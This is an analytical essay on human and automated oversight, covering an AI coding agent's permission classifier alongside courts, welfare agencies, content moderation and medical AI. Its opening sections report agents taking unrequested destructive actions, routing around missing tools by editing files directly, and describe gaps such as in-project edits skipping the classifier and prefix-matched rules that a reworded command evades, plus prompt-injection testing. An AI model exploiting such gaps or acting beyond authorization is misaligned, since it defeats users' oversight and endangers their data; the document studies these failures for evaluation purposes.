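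Many users had already stopped approving actions individually. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode was little or no checking.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. Some reports involved both problems. A prompt usually shows the command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful user can approve a routine-looking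 script without knowing what it contains.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of seven on the ten-point harm scale meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

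Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at that severity level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised since March that auto mode should not replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work in manual sessions, which could produce a gap even if the two checks were equally good. Comparing sessions with similar access to live systems would help rule this out.

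The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share of those sessions with serious harm would look lower. There could be a bias in the other direction, because agents in auto mode probably take more actions per session and so have more chances to do damage. Users' allow rules apply in manual mode too, so some of the harmful actions there may have run without a prompt asking anyone to approve them.

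The field data at least come from people working on their own projects, unlike the trial data. Both suggest a benefit, but its size in everyday work remains uncertain.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic paid for outside testing before it made auto mode the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

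Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. The company made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The result is weak evidence about the classifier, though, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks.

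*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an agent ignores a malicious instruction, it never proposes the harmful action, so nobody learns whether the defence would have stopped it. The paper's method presents each defence with a range of actions that the task does not need and records which ones it would allow. Across five defences, including auto mode, the amount of unnecessary access left open varied widely, and a defence's success rate against attacks did not predict how much it left open.

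Results were much worse when users' instructions were vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in running and maintaining software systems. The instructions made the user's aim clear but didn't specify exactly what the agent could act on or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

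This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions in the test were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When an agent lacked the usual tool for a clean-up task, it often got the same result by editing files directly. Even among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task, and do not regard the two results as contradictory. They ran their test in April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Edits inside the project still skip the classifier.

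The classifier is also less reliable when a command's text does not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" for itself. A classifier that reads only the command cannot tell the two apart, and neither can a person looking at a permission prompt, so both would fail on the same cases.

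In the main test, 14.8% of 682 tasks ended in harm with auto mode, against 19.7% with no approval step. With the harm hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither is an Anthropic model, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use. The runs without approval also used different agent software, which may account for some of the difference.

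Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in a sealed copy of the workspace and showing the classifier what changed. If the classifier rejects the changes, the system restores the earlier state. When this replaced auto mode's own check inside Claude Code, with the same models, the share of tasks that resulted in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in the main test and from 62.7% to 6.9% on tasks where the harm was hidden. The new check wrongly blocked only 2% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. Wu and colleagues tested their own system, partly on a benchmark they had built, and neither benchmark included an attacker who knew how the system worked. A summary of effects could also help human reviewers, who have the same difficulty with opaque commands.

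These studies show that the classifier is far from reliable on hard cases, but they were not designed to test whether people would do better on them. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still let through 11% of the commands in the trial, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage whichever check failed.

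### Work that people still check themselves

Some of Anthropic's customers follow its advice to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

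Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built an escalation prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. He dropped it once auto mode was available. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions over several weeks included a block. The company takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the article does not report how many of those blocks were correct.

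The company advises reviewing production changes by hand, even though its own trial found that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense for a reviewer who chooses a few sessions to examine closely, knows the system and expects to be held responsible for the result. The trial did not test such reviewers, so it is unknown how much better they would do.

In manual mode, the user's approval replaces the classifier, so someone who leaves auto mode for the most dangerous work gives up the check that performed better in the trial. An ask rule can instead require a person's approval only for certain actions, such as publishing code, while the classifier continues to check the others. Prompts then stay rare enough that the user might read them. However, the rule matches a command by how it begins, so the agent can publish code without a prompt if it happens to write the command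 another way.

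## Records of human review in courts, agencies and online platforms

Governments rely on people to check automated decisions, often because a law or policy requires it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that call for such checks. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

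Green concludes that people cannot do what these policies require of them. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign off on them. Staff with real discretion tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. None of the policies defines "meaningful". The qualities associated with it in the policies are power to disagree, understanding of the system, and attention to all the relevant information, each of which either does not improve decisions or is very hard to achieve.

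Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it cannot change any sentence.

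Green proposes "institutional oversight" in place of these policies. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. If staff were to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. People would still be in charge, but mostly as humans in command.

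Green would by default let people decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion or the algorithm is not trustworthy. The algorithm therefore has to pass a test that the existing human process does not, even though Green cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants.

Much of the evidence against human discretion comes from experiments, many of them with laypeople. Records of real decisions give a more mixed picture.

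### Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. Many judges receive a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, along with a recommendation they are free to ignore. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time.

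It is hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so their records indicate how often such defendants would get into trouble if all of them were released. From this the researchers estimated what would happen if the court released everyone below a given score. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge would otherwise look more accurate by detaining more people.

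On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health,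 drug use and money.

A court that abolished overrides would therefore reduce misconduct on average but lose the contribution of its best judges. It could not easily identify those judges from their CVs, because their backgrounds and experience were similar to those of other judges, except that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Overrides have also tended to favour white defendants. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). A tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap in releases without increasing the number of releases. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. Judges might defend such differences by citing facts that the score leaves out, but if most judges elsewhere resemble those whom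 Angelova and colleagues studied, using those facts often makes their decisions worse.

Judges may accept a recommendation without agreeing with it. The economist Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges, who can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

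### Employment clerks in Poland

Overrides were far rarer in Polish job centres. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About a third were assigned the lowest profile, which gave them access to almost no help. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile.

Counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, according to early ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur's later *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025) puts the share below 4%.

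Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how. But each change required a written justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They also had little time, with 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions that the software could not answer from existing records. Some counsellors feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

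In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, so the low override rate did not mean that staff trusted the system.

Staff could also influence the result through the answers they entered. For example, the list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, and others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. The override statistics did not capture choices made during data entry. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against their profile.

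It is also unclear what a correct profile would have been. Internal documents show that the ministry tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. Profiles were legally supposed to reflect people's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had set the boundaries largely to divide up a limited budget, and a counsellor who changed one person's profile could not change those boundaries.

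Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won a court case that forced the ministry to disclose the scoring rules, and Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal. The tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in statute what data the system could use, and the government then withdrew the system. This fits Green's argument that someone needs to examine the whole system, although in this case the examination came four years late.

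### Child-welfare call screeners

The best evidence against Green's first conclusion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records from several public services. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

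The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores shown to screeners were incorrect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions. Deliberately showing screeners incorrect scores as an experiment would have been unethical.

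The screeners paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. After visiting the investigated families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, screeners were just as likely to investigate a case that should have scored high.

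The screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the system labelled mandatory and 57% of those it mislabelled as mandatory. Getting a supervisor's approval to reject a label takes effort, and a screener may reasonably worry more about leaving a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success mainly to information that did not come from the score. The screeners heard or read the details of the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct values. This made the two checks less dependent on each other. The screeners also had the authority to disagree with the score and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff hired later might not do as well because they would have less practice reading the raw records.

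Polish counsellors could talk to the person concerned, but they had only minutes and good reason not to challenge the result. The bail judges' results are harder to explain, because the judges had extra information and wide discretion, yet most of them made things worse. One possible reason is that their task was harder and required a different skill. The screeners were catching scores that conflicted with records they could check, while the judges were trying to predict people's behaviour better than a working model.

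The Allegheny study has several limits. It measures errors against the recalculated score, which is still only a prediction. Some original scores differed from the recalculated ones because information about a family had changed since the call, not because of the fault. Nobody visited most of the families whom the screeners turned away, so the study cannot show how many children the screeners missed. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

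Unlike the Kentucky judges, the screeners did not noticeably widen racial gaps in how they responded to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that part of the Kentucky gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Human review can therefore produce unequal results across a state even if each judge treats all defendants alike.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking from a process that depended on it. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Before the scheme, staff investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. From 2016, software sent out the notices and left it to recipients to prove they owed nothing. If recipients did not supply their income details, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year.

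Averaging annual income gives the wrong fortnightly figure for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which the person had truthfully reported no income, and calculate a debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

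Having an official approve each notice again would have achieved little if that official had seen only the averaged figures. Staff had previously contributed the pay records, which could show that the discrepancy was harmless.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in court, but kept using the method on other people. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until late 2019, and in 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

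### Appeals on online platforms

Social media platforms make far more decisions than any welfare agency and usually involve people only after a decision is made. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and automated systems took down 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). The number of human moderators covering the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

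The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge platforms' content moderation decisions. Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures do not separate automated decisions from those of human moderators.

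The appeals have corrected a great many mistakes, but the 30% is the share of appealed decisions that were reversed, not the platforms' error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 100,000 of the removals, and the platform correctly reverses 30,000. The error rate is 3% if all the other removals were justified, and 30% if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. The appeals alone cannot show where in that range the true rate lies, or rule out a higher one.

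People who believe they have a good case are more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 30%. But many people with a good case never bother, especially over a single comment, and some may not know how. A confusing appeals process would also reduce the number of reversals a platform reports. The Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta does not give users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

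In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million items, 93.8% of them automatically, and later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. By TikTok's own figure, about 2.5 million automated removals were wrong. The real number is higher if TikTok treats a removal as accurate when nobody appeals. Having people review a random sample of removals, contested or not, would give a better estimate.

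Appeals against removals also reveal only false alarms, because people whose harmful posts the system missed have no reason to complain. Some independent bodies, which users can turn to after the platform, take complaints about content left up, but someone has to notice the post and care enough to pursue it. One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes with platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

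In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The share was over three-quarters in Appeals Centre Europe's first report, but according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, this included cases that users won by default because the platform had not sent the content. Both figures are weak evidence about ordinary decisions because they come from few disputes, brought by determined complainants.

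Even platforms' basic counts of automated moderation have been unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) says that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but none in the EU's public database. Since early 2026, platforms have had to use a common template for these reports, which makes such contradictions easier to find, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

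### What an override rate can show

Agencies often know how many automated decisions their staff change, but not how many they should have changed. The override rate depends on how often the machine is wrong (e), what share of its errors the reviewer corrects (c), and what share of its correct decisions the reviewer overturns (f):

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different combinations can give the same override rate. In the invented examples below, all decisions are yes or no, and reviewers override 1% of them.

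| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

An agency that saw only the override rate could not tell the three reviewers apart. The one in the top row is perfect, the one in the middle row misses nearly every error, and the one in the bottom row overrides at random and doubles the number of errors.

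Some official guidance nevertheless treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human review is not genuine. That suspicion is reasonable, particularly if reviewers have only seconds per case. But setting a target rate of disagreement would be harmful, because staff could meet it by reversing decisions at random. Green adds that if an agency expects to need many overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

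The override rate is more informative when an agency breaks it down by racial group, by reviewer and over time. If reviewers override the same score more often for one racial group than another, the agency should find out why. If the agency assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides ten times as often as another, the outcome depends partly on who gets the case. A rate that stays flat after the system develops a serious fault suggests that reviewers aren't checking the scores against other information.

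To learn whether overrides help, an agency needs evidence of the right answer, such as a later outcome or a known fault like the one in Allegheny County. Without that evidence, it can still measure how strongly a model's scores influence reviewers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. If an applicant's score changes for arbitrary reasons and the decision changes with it, the reviewer has let an arbitrary difference affect the outcome, regardless of which decision was right.

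## Records of human review in medicine

In medicine, it often becomes clear later whether a decision was right, whereas courts have no record of what the defendants they detain would have done if released. If a radiologist calls back a healthy woman after a breast scan, further tests usually clear her. If the radiologist misses a tumour, it may cause symptoms within a year or two. Researchers can therefore compare ways of combining people and machines by the harm each one fails to prevent.

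### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which scans need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and the interim results.

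Software randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after her scan. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI could not clear a scan or call a woman back by itself. If it failed to produce a score, the scan went through the usual reading.

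The radiologists could see the score. They first looked at each scan without the AI's marks, then looked again with suspicious areas marked if the score was 8 to 10. They were instructed to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some grew after the scan, so no reader could have found them, but random assignment should spread those evenly between the groups. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening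 with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the interim figures and with detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Measure | Women included | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan readings | 80,000 | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Healthy women called back | 80,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 106,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
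| Interval cancers | 106,000 | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 106,000 | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save 4.6 months of work for one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the raw counts suggest. The researchers aimed to show that the new method would produce at most 20% more interval cancers than the old one. The rate was 12% lower with the new method, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that the new method was not much worse, but did not establish whether it was better.

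The share of cancers that screening found rose mainly because radiologists found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Two large random groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers at the start. Many of the extra ones were probably tumours that would have been found after the two years of follow-up, or would never have caused harm. Patients benefit when a dangerous tumour is found early, but not from treatment for a harmless one. Lång and colleagues were concerned about such unnecessary treatment because the interim results included 60 in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI group and 38 in the control group. The European panel was more optimistic because most of the extra cancers in the later analysis were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

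### Where the second radiologist was needed

The interim results show how unevenly the work was distributed:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found | Radiologists per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 2 |

For scans scored 1 to 7, a second radiologist would have read thousands for each cancer present, and people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare. The trial kept the second reader for the 7% of scans that contained 85% of the cancers found. It also gave the radiologists the AI's scores and marks, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. A third group with two readers and AI support for every scan would have helped to separate their effects.

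The first reader still mattered, because screening would have missed 36 of its 244 cancers if the AI had cleared every scan that scored below 10. Clearing only scans that scored 1 to 7 would have missed six cancers and avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings. A health service with too few radiologists might consider that tradeoff, but MASAI did not test it.

The AI is also weakest on the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports a retrospective study of scans from Norway's screening programme. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second essentially unchanged, so the upgrade helped most with cancers that radiologists were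 already finding. Some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening, which explains part of the gap, but the rest suggests that the same scans are hard for both radiologists and the AI.

### Showing or hiding the machine's opinion

MASAI's layers were not independent. Radiologists knew the AI's score, and the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that part of Sweden. Lång and colleagues showed the score deliberately, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to be more willing to call women back when the risk was high and less willing when it was low.

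They concluded that this did no harm, because the share of healthy women called back stayed the same. That share measures only unnecessary alarms. A radiologist falsely reassured by a low score would miss a cancer, and the later figures on interval cancers are a better test of that. Those figures show no large increase, although Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time.

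*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the scan went to a meeting for discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading.

In MASAI, a scan that the AI scored 10 went no further if both radiologists dismissed it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a scan that the AI flagged went to a second discussion even if both radiologists had dismissed it. This protects against two people making the same mistake, but it adds work, whereas MASAI's design cut the radiologists' workload by almost half. Neither study compared showing radiologists the AI's score with hiding it, so the case for independent judgment rests more on reliability theory and the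 laboratory experiments than on these results. MASAI directly supports concentrating human review where the risk is highest.

### Endoscopists after AI

A person who works with AI every day may become a less effective check when the AI is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

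In late 2021, the colonoscopy centres studied by Budzyń and colleagues introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

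| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points without AI (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5 points) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

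But AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, doctors would have found fewer even if their skills had not declined. The records lack a reason for more than a third of the examinations without AI, so the researchers could not fully adjust for such a difference.

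The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. This may be because the best doctors had the most skill to lose, or because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it cannot show whether they had begun to hurry. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

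Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time probably did not affect the doctors' skills, because such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. This weakens their own explanation, since by the same reasoning a few months with AI should not have eroded those skills either. A loss of attention is more plausible over that period, and it might be quicker to reverse.

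The harm to patients is uncertain too. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods, but found too few to rule out a difference. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring.

A trial could settle much of this by assigning some doctors to work with AI and others without it over the same months, then testing everyone without AI. Any change in the patients or the season would affect both groups.

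Possible loss of skill also complicates the evidence for AI, because trials usually compare doctors using AI with the same doctors working without it. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures are below the rate before AI was introduced. MASAI could have had the same problem, because its radiologists switched between the groups. However, its control group detected 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the interim analysis, close to the programme's earlier rate of about 5, so there is no sign that the radiologists had become worse at reading without AI.

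### Utah's staged withdrawal of doctors

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The app, made by Nolla Health, photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments, and it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

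Physician review decreases in three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself up to about the 500th patient, and a physician reviews them daily after they go out. From then on, physicians check a sample each week. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the second stage as 500 patients, which would bring the total for the first two stages to 600.

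If 100 cases contain no faults, the fault rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n rule. If the next 400 are also free of faults, the limit for all 500 falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for a common and mild fault, such as choosing a cream that is stronger than necessary, but it is weak evidence about a rare and serious one. If the system mistook something dangerous for acne in one patient in 1,000, the first 100 patients would have a 90% chance of including no such case, and the first 500 would have a 61% chance.

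These limits also hold only if the physician notices every fault. If physicians caught only half, a clean record over 100 cases would be compatible with a fault rate of about 6%. Approval fatigue could raise that figure.

Physicians are unlikely to agree with every recommendation in the pilot. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so physicians might disagree with as many as four of the first 100. Four disagreements would be consistent with a long-run disagreement rate of anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Some would be matters of taste and others real errors, so the pilot needs a rule, set in advance, for which disagreements count and how many would stop it from moving to the next stage. The agreement figure would be more convincing if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the system's recommendation.

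The same change would make the first stage more informative, and with only 100 patients the extra work would be small. But if the physician has only the photographs and answers that the AI used, neither will know about an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. Contacting patients a few weeks later would reveal harm that both had missed.

Reviewing prescriptions after the fact is easier to defend for acne creams than for most medicines, because a physician can usually correct a poor choice the next day. Utah's other pilots carry greater risks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication. The programme began in January 2026, and doctors were still reviewing every order in July, but the company expected to automate renewals fully soon (The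 Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The board overseeing that programme had five AI specialists and no doctors. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. AI specialists can count how often a physician disagrees with the system, but judging which disagreements could injure someone takes medical knowledge. Nolla did work with the medical board before its launch.

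A pilot by a third company, Legion Health, keeps human review for particular risks however well the system performs. The Utah Department of Commerce describes rules that pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. Escalation based on those signs depends on the AI recognising them, so the patient's right to ask for a person is a useful second route that works even if the AI misses them.

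In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026), a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". According to Sunil, Bressman is not necessarily against AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. A few hundred supervised cases are far fewer than a doctor sees in training, and they test only the version in use at the time. If a company changes its model after the 500th patient, physicians should go back to reviewing every case until the new version has its own record.

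## Accident investigations: when people or machines had the last word

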